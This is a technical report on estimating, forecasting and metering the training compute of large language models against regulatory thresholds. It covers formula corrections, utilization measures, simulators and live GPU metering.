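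Few teams train at such long contexts throughout, because it is expensive. Erben and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on contexts of about 8,000 tokens and used 131,000 for only about 5% of its training. For that model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation. If the example team divided its training in the same way, attention would add 27% when counting all positions, for a total of 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An operator therefore needs to know how many tokens the job will process at each context length, because assuming the maximum length throughout would give 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP and trigger a needless review.

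According to the 2020 paper, attention is small enough to ignore when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. The Commission cites that paper for the formula but, in a footnote, compares a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This appears to be a mistake. The example model has 70 billion parameters, and a twelfth of its context length of 131,072 is about 11,000, so it easily passes the Commission's test even though attention would more than double its compute. It fails the original test because its width is only 8,192. A company that borrows the Commission's method should use the original test.

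The attention term can also be too high, because some newer models use sparse attention, which reads only selected tokens. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes two such models, the Chinese GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GLM-5 first runs a lightweight scoring step over all earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest. If the example model did this at a context of 131,072, its main attention step would add about 4% instead of 245%, and the scoring step would add some compute on top of that. The standard term would greatly overestimate the compute for such a job, which can cause an unnecessary review but wouldn't cause reviewers to miss a job that exceeds the threshold.

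### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Compute depends on the number of parameters active for a token, while the total number mainly determines how much memory the model needs.

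DeepSeek-V3 is a well-documented case. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give very different estimates:

- **Active parameters:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- **All parameters:** 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

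The larger figure would put V3 far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the smaller one puts it well below.

DeepSeek's GPU-hours confirm that the smaller figure, estimated from active parameters, is about right. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same BF16 peak rate. At that rate, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the smaller figure implies a plausible utilization of 35%. The estimate from all parameters is impossible because it would have required more than six times the BF16 peak, or three times the FP8 peak.

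Zhao and colleagues give a more complete count of about 250 billion operations per token at a context of 4,096, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the implied utilization to 39%, which matches the rate they measured.

Attention accounts for most of the difference, but the standard attention term underestimates its contribution. With V3's width of 7,168 and 61 layers, that term adds only 11 billion operations per token, excluding masked positions. The term is too low because V3's attention step is much wider than the rest of the model. It has 128 parallel parts, called heads, and each compares tokens using 192 numbers and combines them using 128. Using those sizes gives 31 billion operations per token, which brings the total to 253 billion. An operator therefore needs the number and size of the heads, as well as the model's width,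 for an accurate estimate.

The operator can also calculate the number of active parameters instead of relying on the employee's figure. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the entries needed from V3's configuration. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. Each of 58 layers has 257 experts, for a total of 656 billion parameters. In each of these layers, a token passes through only nine experts, eight that the router picks and one that handles every token, so only 23 billion of those parameters are active. The attention matrices and the remaining layers account for another 14 billion active parameters.

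Parts of a model that exist only for training are easy to overlook. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that V3 has another 14 billion parameters in a module that predicts an additional token ahead. This module has a single layer, so it probably adds only a few percent to the total compute.

### Fine-tuning with frozen parameters

Teams often adapt an existing model by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged, or frozen. This saves less compute than it might seem. The model still needs all its parameters for the forward pass, and the backward pass still has to carry the error through the frozen layers to reach the trained ones. It skips only the calculation of how to adjust the frozen parameters. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six:

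compute ≈ (4 × all parameters + 2 × trained parameters) × tokens

Suppose the example team added 200 million new parameters to an existing 70-billion-parameter model and trained only those, again on 1 trillion tokens. The job would take 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, two thirds as much as training the whole model. An employee who entered only the 200 million trained parameters in the standard formula would get 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 200 times too low.

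The saving is larger if the team trains only the last layers, because the backward pass can stop when it reaches the frozen layers, which then need two operations per parameter. If the team trained the last 10 of the 80 layers, the job would take about 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP. The operator can use the factor of four for all frozen parameters as a cautious default.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and the writing has a cost too. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the program trains once on everything the model writes, then, leaving out attention:

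compute ≈ 8 × parameters × prompts × attempts per prompt × tokens per attempt

The configuration normally sets the number of prompts and attempts, but the length of an attempt depends on what the model writes. Suppose a team trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 million prompts with 64 attempts at each. If the attempts average 8,000 tokens, the job takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model starts writing longer answers and the average rises to 30,000 tokens, the job takes 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and crosses the threshold with no change to the configuration.

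The configuration usually contains a maximum length, which gives an upper limit on compute. With a maximum of 131,072 tokens, the job in this example could take 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding attention, which is 16 times the expected amount. An operator who relied on that limit would send most large reinforcement learning jobs to review.

Training compute is easier to predict than generation compute. In *CWM*, some machines generate attempts while others train on them. The training machines process batches of a fixed size, padded where necessary, so the number of steps determines their compute. The batches include text the model didn't write, such as the output of programs it ran. The model isn't trained to imitate this text but still has to process it, so an estimate based only on generated tokens would be too low.

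### Counting operations automatically

Formulas like these require someone to understand the model's design. The alternative is to run the actual training code for a few steps and have software count the operations. PyTorch, the most common framework for training language models, includes a tool for this called FlopCounterMode. It works in four stages:

1. The user turns the counter on and runs a training step, including the backward pass.
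2. The counter intercepts each operation that PyTorch performs.
3. For matrix multiplications, attention and a few other expensive operations, it calculates the number of FLOP from the dimensions of the inputs. It counts everything else as zero.
4. It adds up the results for the step, and the user multiplies the total by the planned number of steps.

If the example job processes 4 million tokens per step, it needs 250,000 steps. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, each step takes 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP if we count all attention positions, so the total is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

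A trace like this handles unusual designs without a special formula. Erben and colleagues point out that the standard formula underestimates compute for models that use the same parameters several times for each input. A counter includes every use. The trace also doesn't need the full cluster, because PyTorch can run many models with placeholder data that has dimensions but no contents. This may not work for mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determines which experts run.

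However, Epoch AI found that automatic counters can be very inaccurate and advises caution. Several things can go wrong:

- **Custom code:** Teams often write their own fast routines for expensive operations. FlopCounterMode counts these as zero unless someone supplies a formula, so it could miss most of the attention term.
- **Several processes:** A large job usually runs one process per GPU, and a counter in one process sees only that process's work. In the example, the user would have to multiply the result by 1,024, and even that is inexact if the GPUs have unequal shares.
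- **Recomputation:** The counter includes recomputed activations, which the company's rule may exclude. With full recomputation, the example total would rise to 6.5 × 10^23.
- **Later changes:** The first steps may not resemble the rest. DeepSeek-V3 trained at a context of 4,096 tokens before moving to 32,000 and then 128,000, and a trace of its first steps would have missed the more expensive ones.
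- **Other programs:** If a separate program generates text for reinforcement learning, the counter in the training program won't see it.

An operator can catch most large errors by comparing the compute count from the trace with the estimate from the formula. For a dense model at a short context, the two should agree to within about 20% when recomputation is turned off. If the trace count is much lower, it probably does not include some operations.

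A trace takes too long to run inside Slurm's submission plugin. The company could instead have a separate tool run it beforehand and store the result for the plugin to look up.

### What a submission form should ask for

Erben and colleagues say that a basic estimate needs only two numbers for each phase of training: active parameters and tokens. The corrections above need more. A form could ask for the following:

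| Field | Example job | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type of training in each phase | Pre-training only | Selects the formula |
| Layers, width and vocabulary size | 80; 8,192; 128,000 | Checks the number of parameters |
| Attention type, and number and size of heads | Full attention; 64 heads of 128 | Attention term |
| Experts per layer, their size, and how many each token uses | None | Active parameters |
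| Trained and frozen parameters | 70 billion trained, none frozen | Fine-tuning formula |
| Tokens at each context length, including repeats | 1 trillion at 8,192 | Both main terms |
| Tokens per step, and expected and maximum steps | 4 million; 250,000 for both | Checks the number of tokens |
| Prompts, attempts per prompt, and maximum length | Not applicable | Reinforcement learning |
| Other models the job will run or call | None | Work the formula misses |
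| Starting checkpoint | None | Links the job to earlier ones |
| Numerical precision and recomputation | BF16; full recomputation | Compute ceiling and traces |
| Location and version of the code and configuration | The team's repository | Later checks |

Most of these values are already in the configuration file, so a tool could fill in the form. The employee would only have to confirm those values and add the missing ones.

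The form can leave out settings that affect how long a training step takes but hardly change the number of operations it requires. Two examples are how the work is divided among chips and how fast the network is, both of which *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists as inputs for software that simulates training.

Some fields overlap on purpose so they can be checked against each other. Steps multiplied by tokens per step should equal the total number of tokens, and the model's dimensions should give roughly the declared number of parameters. These checks catch typos and misunderstandings, such as entering the dataset size instead of the number of tokens processed.

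The form should also record how the employee arrived at any estimate. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgment, but expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. For the example job, an estimate that leaves out attention would be within that margin at a context of 8,192 tokens but not at 131,072.

### The configuration is also a declaration

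The estimate is only as accurate as the employee's description of the job. The maximum number of steps may be a placeholder that the team never expects to reach, or the team may raise it later. Many training programs also let users override the configuration with command-line options, so a job can have 250,000 steps in its configuration file but run for 750,000 and cross the threshold.

The configuration file can also change after the check, and a job that waits two days in the queue will read whatever the file contains when it starts. An operator can prevent this mismatch with a tool that saves a copy of the code, configuration, and command-line options at submission, calculates the estimate from that copy, and launches the job from it.

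Comparing the estimate with the requested hardware can reveal some false declarations. If the example team declared 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the estimate would be 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, only 3.4% of what 1,024 H100s could do in 14 days. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of a problem. But they warn that such comparisons can't detect fraud reliably, since the developer supplies the information for both. A company can check more reliably because its own scheduler records the GPU-hours. Even so, a low percentage is weak evidence of a false declaration before a job starts, because the employee may have asked for far more time than the job needs.

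A careful employee could avoid that warning by halving the stated number of tokens. The example job would then appear to need 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17% of its ceiling, which is unremarkable for a job with a padded time limit. Code that ignores the configuration would also pass, because the calculation uses only the values in the file.

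## How much does utilization vary, and can it be predicted?

Utilization determines how much computation a GPU does in an hour, so converting GPU-hours into FLOP, or FLOP into days, requires assuming a value for it. A configuration estimate doesn't depend on utilization, since the job needs the same number of operations (4.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the example) however fast its chips run.

| Share of the BF16 peak | FLOP per H100-hour | Time to train the example model | FLOP if the job trains for all 14 days |
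|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1 × 10^17 | 24 days | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10^18 | 12 days | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| 60% | 2.1 × 10^18 | 8 days | 7.4 × 10^23 |

At 20% utilization, the bottom of the usual range that Erben and colleagues give, the example job would reach its time limit with about 42% of the training left.

### Three measures with similar names

People use the word "utilization" for three different measures:

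- GPU utilization is the share of time during which a chip is running any work at all. Monitoring tools usually report this one.
- Model FLOP utilization (MFU) compares the rate of required operations with the chips' peak rate.
- Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is similar to MFU but counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputed activations.

A team can calculate MFU from the speed of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

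MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak rate of all the chips

At 40% MFU, the example job would process about 965,000 tokens per second. With full recomputation, its HFU would be about 53%.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip can have high GPU utilization while its programs wait for data from memory or for other chips.

GPU utilization can be much higher than MFU. On the SAKURAONE cluster, Konishi and colleagues measured a median GPU utilization of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. In separate benchmark runs, they trained a model with GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter design and reported an MFU of 35.9% to 41.2%. An operator who mistook 98.4% for the example job's MFU would estimate 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP over 14 days, when the true figure would be 4.9 × 10^23.

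Smaller jobs on SAKURAONE had much lower GPU utilization, with a median of about 20% for those on one or two nodes. These jobs often prepared data or evaluated models. Large jobs can also have low utilization. Cankur and colleagues found a median of about 20% for the largest jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, perhaps because their GPUs spent so much time waiting for each other.

### Which peak rate?

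An MFU figure means little without the peak rate used to calculate it. Konishi and colleagues divided by 1,979 TFLOP/s, the H100's dense FP8 peak. Their fastest run averaged 815 TFLOP/s on each of its 512 GPUs, or 41.2% of the FP8 peak. The same rate is 82% of the BF16 peak, so the run almost certainly used FP8 for most of its arithmetic.

An operator who applied 41.2% utilization to the BF16 peak would therefore estimate only half the FLOP the chips performed. At the speed of that run, a job with the example's GPUs and time limit would perform 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the approval threshold. H100s have reached this speed in practice, but the benchmark lasted only 58 minutes, so it doesn't show that a team could sustain it for two weeks.

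Many runs mix number formats, and then neither peak is right. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run on 6,144 GPUs and calculates an effective peak, which for two formats is:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (FP8 operations ÷ FP8 peak + BF16 operations ÷ BF16 peak)

A chip's effective peak is the total number of operations divided by the shortest time in which the chip could perform them. If an H100 performed 80% of its operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16, its effective peak would be about 1,650 TFLOP/s. When the run on 6,144 GPUs used BF16 alone, it processed data at roughly the same speed as it did with FP8, but its MFU was higher because the peak was lower.

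Teams may also count different operations in the numerator. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which were about 2% of the total. For DeepSeek-V3, counting masked attention positions raises MFU from 39% to 44% of the BF16 peak. An operator who collects MFU figures from several teams should therefore also ask for tokens per second and calculate MFU the same way for all of them.

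### Published figures

| Run | Model type | Chip | Reported MFU | Peak used (TFLOP/s) | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE benchmarks | Dense | H100 | 36–41% | 1,979 (FP8) | 711–815 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture-of-experts | H800 | 39% | 989 (BF16) | 385 |
| Beam, steady training | Uses some parameters per token | B300 | 21% | 2,250 (BF16) | 473 |
| Beam, average | Same | B300 | 18% | 2,250 (BF16) | 405 |

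These figures range from 18% to 41%, and the lowest is slightly below what Erben and colleagues usually found. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%, which only the fastest SAKURAONE run achieved. Three projects are a small sample, and developers have less reason to publish poor results.

Beam's MFU was about half of DeepSeek-V3's, but each of its chips performed more useful operations per second because the newer B300 has a much higher peak. A company that moved from H800s to B300s and kept assuming 39% MFU would expect 878 TFLOP/s per chip, almost twice what the Beam team got.

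### Layout, settings and communication

A 70-billion-parameter model in training doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so the team has to divide the work among several GPUs. Large jobs usually combine several methods. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different data and then combine their adjustments. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, usually within one node.

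All of these make GPUs exchange data or wait for each other. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a common form of data parallelism loses about 10% to 15% to communication at 64 GPUs, and a pipeline with four stages loses about 15% to 25% because some stages are idle while it fills and empties.

More GPUs usually mean more communication, but utilization doesn't always fall. When Konishi and colleagues profiled a GPU on SAKURAONE, it spent 16.4% of its time on communication in a 256-GPU run and 19.3% in a 512-GPU run. But MFU rose from 38.3% to 41.2%, possibly because the larger run also used larger batches. They reported 35.9% for 768 GPUs, but the throughput in tokens per second implies about 39%, so the reported drop may be wrong.

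Much of the gap between MFU and 100% arises while the GPUs are computing. In the 512-GPU run, the profiled GPU spent 78% of its time on computation. If that GPU was typical, the chips ran at about 53% of the FP8 peak while computing.

The settings of the training program can matter more than the number of GPUs. Jia, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*, measured how long one step of a training job took under different settings:

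| Setting | Seconds per step | MFU if the original were 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 5.62 | 40% |
| Recomputation turned on | 7.07 | 32% |
| Fast attention routine turned off | 7.74 | 29% |
| Optimizer moved out of GPU memory | 11.98 | 19% |

The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, and moving it off the GPU saves GPU memory but slows the job. A team that runs short of memory might do this after submitting its forecast, and the job would take twice as long.

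Jia and colleagues also ran an automated search over the settings of a production job that experts had already tuned, and the best result improved MFU by only 3.1%. A well-tuned job is therefore more likely to run much slower than planned than to run much faster, unless the team changes the number format.

Some of the variation is outside the team's control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning nodes at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower, because its data has to travel through congested parts of the network. The scheduler chooses the nodes after the job is submitted, so the team can't account for node placement in its forecast unless the scheduler reliably keeps a job's nodes close together.

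Sharing a network with other jobs can also slow a job down. *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two jobs shared a network, steps took 33% longer on average than when a job ran alone, and up to 114% longer. However, the test cluster had only 16 older GPUs and a 5-gigabit-per-second connection between its two servers. Each SAKURAONE node has eight 400-gigabit-per-second connections, so the effect is probably much smaller on clusters built for training.

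### Stragglers

GPUs in a training job have to synchronize many times in each step, so one slow worker, called a straggler, can hold up thousands of others. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,079 language model jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024. Each job used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6% used 5,000 or more.

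Nobody can observe directly how fast a job would have run without stragglers, so the researchers simulated it:

1. They recorded when each computation and each exchange of data began and ended, usually for a tenth of the job's steps.
2. They replaced the recorded durations with a typical value for that kind of operation, so that no worker was slower than the rest.
3. They replayed the step with these durations, keeping the rule that each operation waits for the ones it depends on.
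4. They compared the simulated time with the actual one.

Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours. In the worst-affected tenth of jobs, they wasted at least 21.3%. If the example team's forecast of 40% MFU ignored stragglers, a 10.4% loss would stretch the job from 12 days to 13.4. A 21.3% loss would stretch it to more than 15 days, and the scheduler would kill it before it finished.

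The team's uneven division of work was a more common cause of slowdowns than broken hardware. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last stage of the pipeline, which has the extra task of turning the model's results into predictions. Broken hardware was rarely the main cause, as the slowest 3% of workers accounted for most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs. However, those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

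Variation in text length was another common cause of slowdowns. Attention time grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens takes far longer to process than 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. This variation affected about a fifth of the jobs and made them 34% slower on average.

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown. They suggest this is because engineers watch the largest jobs more closely and tune them better. The percentages may differ elsewhere because ByteDance had ample network capacity and the study left out jobs whose recordings were unsuitable or whose simulated times didn't match the real ones.

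Within a job slowed by stragglers, most steps were slow by about the same amount, and the 90th-percentile slowdown was only 6% above the job's overall slowdown. A short sample of steps can therefore show how much stragglers will slow the whole job, as long as their causes don't change.

### Start-ups and failures

While a job loads software and checkpoints, it holds its GPUs but does no training. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of jobs on another ByteDance cluster. Jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took 6 to 7 minutes to start, and some took 15 minutes or more. Most large jobs started between two and eight times because of failures, debugging or changes to the settings.

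Start-up time is a small loss for the example two-week job, since eight start-ups of seven minutes each would take less than an hour. But one job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours. If each took six minutes, the GPUs spent about 12% of that time starting up.

Training can also be slow for a while after a restart. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady training but averaged 18% with the warm-up after restarts included. A similar loss would stretch the example job from 12 days to 14, its entire time limit. The 18% covers only the steps that the job executed, so it doesn't include time when no steps were running.

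Hardware can also slow down without failing. Jia and colleagues describe a job whose steps took 6.38 seconds when the engineers expected 5.63. One node had overheated and slowed down, and the job recovered once the engineers removed that node.

### Reinforcement learning

Utilization is harder to forecast in reinforcement learning because the program alternates between generating attempts and training on them. *RollPacker* (2025) explains that in the usual setup, training can't begin until the model has finished every attempt in the batch. A few very long attempts can therefore leave most of the GPUs idle.

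Developers can reduce the waiting by overlapping generation and training. *ReFlow* (2026) separates the two and reports up to 2.06 times the throughput on up to 128 GPUs. Part of that gain may come from training on the same attempts more than once, which ReFlow also allows, so the chips may not have performed twice as many operations. Still, a team that updates its software could get far more computation from the same GPU-hours than it did in earlier jobs.

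Both works report speedups, which can't be converted to MFU without knowing how fast the original system was. Steps per hour are not a substitute, because answers vary in length and one step can involve much more work than another. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measures speed in tokens per second for this reason. A speed measured on the first day may also be out of date by the second week if answers have grown longer.

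### Predicting the time per step

For pre-training, a team can predict utilization by estimating how long each step will take. In the example, each step processes 4 million tokens and takes about 4.1 seconds at 40% MFU. If a step took 10% longer, MFU would be 36%.

Engineers use simulators to predict step times, mainly so that they can compare parallel layouts without trying each one on a full cluster. Dong and colleagues describe how these programs work:

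1. The simulator divides the model according to the chosen layout and assigns the parts to chips.
2. It works out which computations and data transfers have to wait for others.
3. It estimates how long each one takes.
4. It adds up the times, allowing for operations that overlap.

Simulators differ most in the third step. Calculon calculates the times from formulas and the hardware's specifications, while vTrain uses times measured on real chips. Sailor, a system by Strati and colleagues for training on mixed GPUs, also measures the model's layers on real hardware. Its simulator then adds up the time of the slowest pipeline, the time to combine the adjustments from different copies, and the time to update the parameters.

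| Simulator | Who tested it | Test | Average error in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTrain | Dong and colleagues | 1.8-billion-parameter model, six layouts | 1.86% |
| Calculon | Dong and colleagues | Same | 8.88% |
| Sailor | Strati and colleagues | 350-million-parameter model, identical GPUs | 6% (rivals: 10–20%) |
| Sailor | Strati and colleagues | Same model, three types of GPU | 4.5% (rivals: 28–69%) |
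| Phantora | Jia and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter model, 32 GPUs | 12–64% |
| SimAI | Jia and colleagues | 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 77.2% |

An error of a few percent would be more than good enough for an approval check, but the best results come from small models and depend on good measurements. In a separate test on eight layouts, Dong and colleagues found that vTrain's error was 2.08% with measurements from ten varied layouts and 11.77% with measurements from six that covered only the extremes of tensor parallelism.

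An estimated total can also be accurate when the estimates of its parts are not. vTrain's estimates of the communication time that didn't overlap with computation were off by 136%, on an error scale with a maximum of 200%. This mattered little in this test, but it could matter more for a job on 1,024 GPUs, where communication may take up a larger share of each step.

The researchers who reported poor results for SimAI and Phantora were presenting a competing tool. They say SimAI made errors because it ignores delays between pipeline stages and the extra work in mixture-of-experts models, so it might do better on a dense model. Even so, an operator shouldn't trust a simulator on a new kind of model until someone has checked it against real runs.

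Sailor's largest advantage is in predicting memory use, where its average error was 5.56%, compared with 12.5% to 74% for its rivals. Accurate memory predictions help a team avoid layouts that don't fit on its GPUs, but the team can't use them to tell how fast a job will run.

#### Running part of the job for real

PrismLLM, a tool by Jia and colleagues, instead runs the actual training code on a few GPUs and imitates the others. It first runs the job's processes in turn to record what each one does, then times them in small groups while other GPUs stand in for the rest of the cluster. It uses these timings to build a schedule for the whole job. Finally, it runs a few processes for real, replays the others according to the schedule, and measures how long a step takes.

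Jia's team tested PrismLLM against real jobs on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, with mixture-of-experts models of 235 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Its predictions of step time were off by 0.58% on average and by 1.98% at most, and each prediction needed only 16 to 48 GPUs. These results are much stronger evidence for large jobs than the tests on small models.

The test covered only steady training, though. The researchers compared the tool's prediction with the median of 70 steps after a warm-up, so the results don't reflect restarts or failures. PrismLLM was almost as accurate for jobs with stragglers, with an average error of 0.65%, but the researchers first had to give it the delays measured in the real jobs, which aren't available before a job starts.

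A short trial on the full set of GPUs would include any stragglers present from the start. For the example job, an hour on 1,024 H100s has a compute ceiling of 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP in FP8, less than 1% of the approval threshold, so the trial wouldn't need approval. It would cost about $1,800 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume. But the scheduler might assign different nodes to the main job, and an hour is too short to show how often hardware will fail.

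### What a forecast is good for

A utilization forecast is most useful for setting the time limit. If a trial of the example job runs at 40% MFU, the team knows to expect 12 days of training, plus an allowance for restarts, and has less reason to pad its request. If the trial runs at 20%, the team can fix the problem or request fewer tokens before it wastes two weeks.

The forecast shouldn't change the estimate of a fixed job's total compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's training operations by its MFU to calculate what the chips could have performed at their peak in the same time. For the example job, this comes to 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure fairly measures the hardware the job uses up, and it is the reason the job slightly exceeds the GPU-hour cap based on the BF16 peak. But an operator who compared this figure with the threshold would conclude that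 the job crosses it, when the job needs less than half as many operations.

For an open-ended run, the total depends on utilization, and a forecast that is too low can miss a threshold crossing. If the GPU-hour cap used the fastest measured training speed instead of the theoretical peak, it would hold only until a team trained faster, and teams have every reason to try. That speed is SAKURAONE's 815 TFLOP/s, which would give a cap of about 341,000 GPU-hours, compared with 140,000 at the FP8 peak. The higher cap would avoid many needless reviews, though the example job's request for 344,064 GPU-hours would still slightly exceed it.

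## How can compute be measured during a run, and what happens at the limit?

Once a job is running, an operator can measure its speed instead of forecasting it. The scheduler could then let a job start without approval and stop it if the compute it has used reaches a limit. This would suit the example job, which exceeds the GPU-hour cap but should finish well below the threshold.

Suppose the team asks for 40 days to run the version of the job with a maximum of 3 trillion tokens. At about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, it would cross the threshold on day 29 and finish on day 36.

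Tools that count every operation slow a job down too much for routine use, so the operator has to infer the total from something easier to measure. The main candidates are how long the job holds its GPUs, how many tokens it processes, how active its chips are and how much power they draw.

### GPU time

The Slurm scheduler already records how long each job has held its GPUs. Multiplying that time by the number of GPUs and each GPU's peak rate gives the most the job could have computed so far. Because the scheduler keeps the record, the employee who runs the job can't change it, though an administrator could.

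A compute record can trigger a stop only if it is updated while the job runs. Slurm updates its record about every five minutes, which is frequent enough.

According to the manual that Nielsen quotes, Slurm can gradually discount old usage in the totals it keeps for a group of jobs, which could understate the compute used by long runs. With a half-life of one week, a group that had used the same GPUs continuously for four weeks would show only about nine and a half days of usage. An operator who relies on these totals has to turn the discount off.

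The operator can measure GPU time to within minutes, but converting it to FLOP at the hardware's peak rate overstates the compute used. For a job running at 40% of the BF16 peak, the result is 2.5 times too high, or five times too high if the operator has to allow for FP8, which has twice the peak rate. This method improves on a cap set in advance only because it counts the days the job actually ran instead of the days requested.

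### Tokens reported by the training program

Training programs usually log how many tokens they have processed. To estimate the compute used so far, the operator can multiply this number by the FLOP per token, which is 4.2 × 10^11 for the example model, or 4.8 × 10^11 when attention at a context of 8,192 tokens is included. The program updates its log after every step, about every four seconds in the example.

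Of the four meters, only the token count multiplied by the FLOP per token measures the operations the model requires, which is what the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum want to count. It excludes idle time and recomputation. If the token count is right, any error comes from the FLOP per token. Leaving attention out of that figure would make the example total 7% to 13% too low, depending on whether masked positions are counted.

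The number could be wrong because it comes from code that the employee controls. The employee could misreport it, but honest mistakes are also easy to make. For example, a program might log the tokens that one group of GPUs processed instead of the total for the job.

Crashes cause a smaller error. After a hardware failure, the program reloads its last checkpoint, usually including the token counter, and repeats the steps since then. The counter therefore includes those steps only once, although the chips performed them twice. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the example job would have a failure about every two days. If it saved a checkpoint every hour, it would repeat an average of half an hour of work after each failure, or about 1% of its training. Erben and colleagues cite a similar estimate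 for Llama 3, that failures every three hours reduced its utilization by about 1%.

Erben and colleagues recommend checking this kind of estimate against the hardware. At 40% utilization, the example job should process about 965,000 tokens per second. If the log showed a tenth of that rate, the implied utilization would be 4%, and someone should find out why.

### Activity counters

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads counters built into each chip. The most useful one for AI training gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were active. Cankur and colleagues used such counters on the Perlmutter supercomputer to estimate speed:

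FLOP/s ≈ share of cycles active × peak rate

If the tensor cores of 1,024 H100s were active 53% of the time in BF16, the formula would give 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is the example job's speed with full recomputation, because the counters include every operation the chips perform.

One reading every 10 seconds is enough for a running total. Over the 14-day example job, the operator would have about 121,000 readings for each GPU, and brief spikes and pauses should mostly average out. Perlmutter's administrators use this interval, and users can't change it. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval that DCGM supports. On a node with four GPUs, their tool used about 0.9% of one processor core and stored about 1.5 gigabytes a day. For the whole example job, readings at that rate would take up about 5 terabytes, compared with about 50 gigabytes at 10-second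 intervals.

The conversion to FLOP introduces larger errors. A tensor core can be active without working at full capacity, so the formula can overstate the total. The counter that Cankur and colleagues used combines all number formats, so the operator has to know which peak rate to apply. When a GPU runs several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest one, which tends to overstate the total. If an operator assumed FP8 for the example job with full recomputation, the meter would reach the threshold on day 11, and the scheduler would stop a job that needs less than half the threshold.

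It isn't clear how accurate the formula is when the format is known. Cankur and colleagues used their estimates to sort jobs by whether arithmetic or memory limited them, which takes less precision than measuring a total. They did find that impossible readings, such as activity above 100%, made up less than one in a million.

Normally, only someone with administrator rights on the nodes could falsify the readings. But the readings are labeled with a node name and GPU number, not a job number, so the operator has to match them to jobs. Cankur and colleagues did this using the start and end times in Slurm's records. Matching is simple when each job has whole nodes to itself, but Erben and colleagues warn that if several programs share a GPU, nobody can tell how much of the utilization belongs to each.

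A live meter also has to collect the readings in one place while the job runs. Sheinberg and colleagues instead stored them on each node and combined them later, so that one broken node wouldn't affect the rest. If a node stops reporting, the operator should count its GPUs at their peak rate until the readings return, because a broken monitor would otherwise look the same as an idle chip.

### Power draw

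Chips draw more power when they do more work, so an operator can estimate the number of operations from the energy used. The GPUs have their own power sensors. The operator can also put meters on the racks, and these meters work even if someone has tampered with the software on the nodes.

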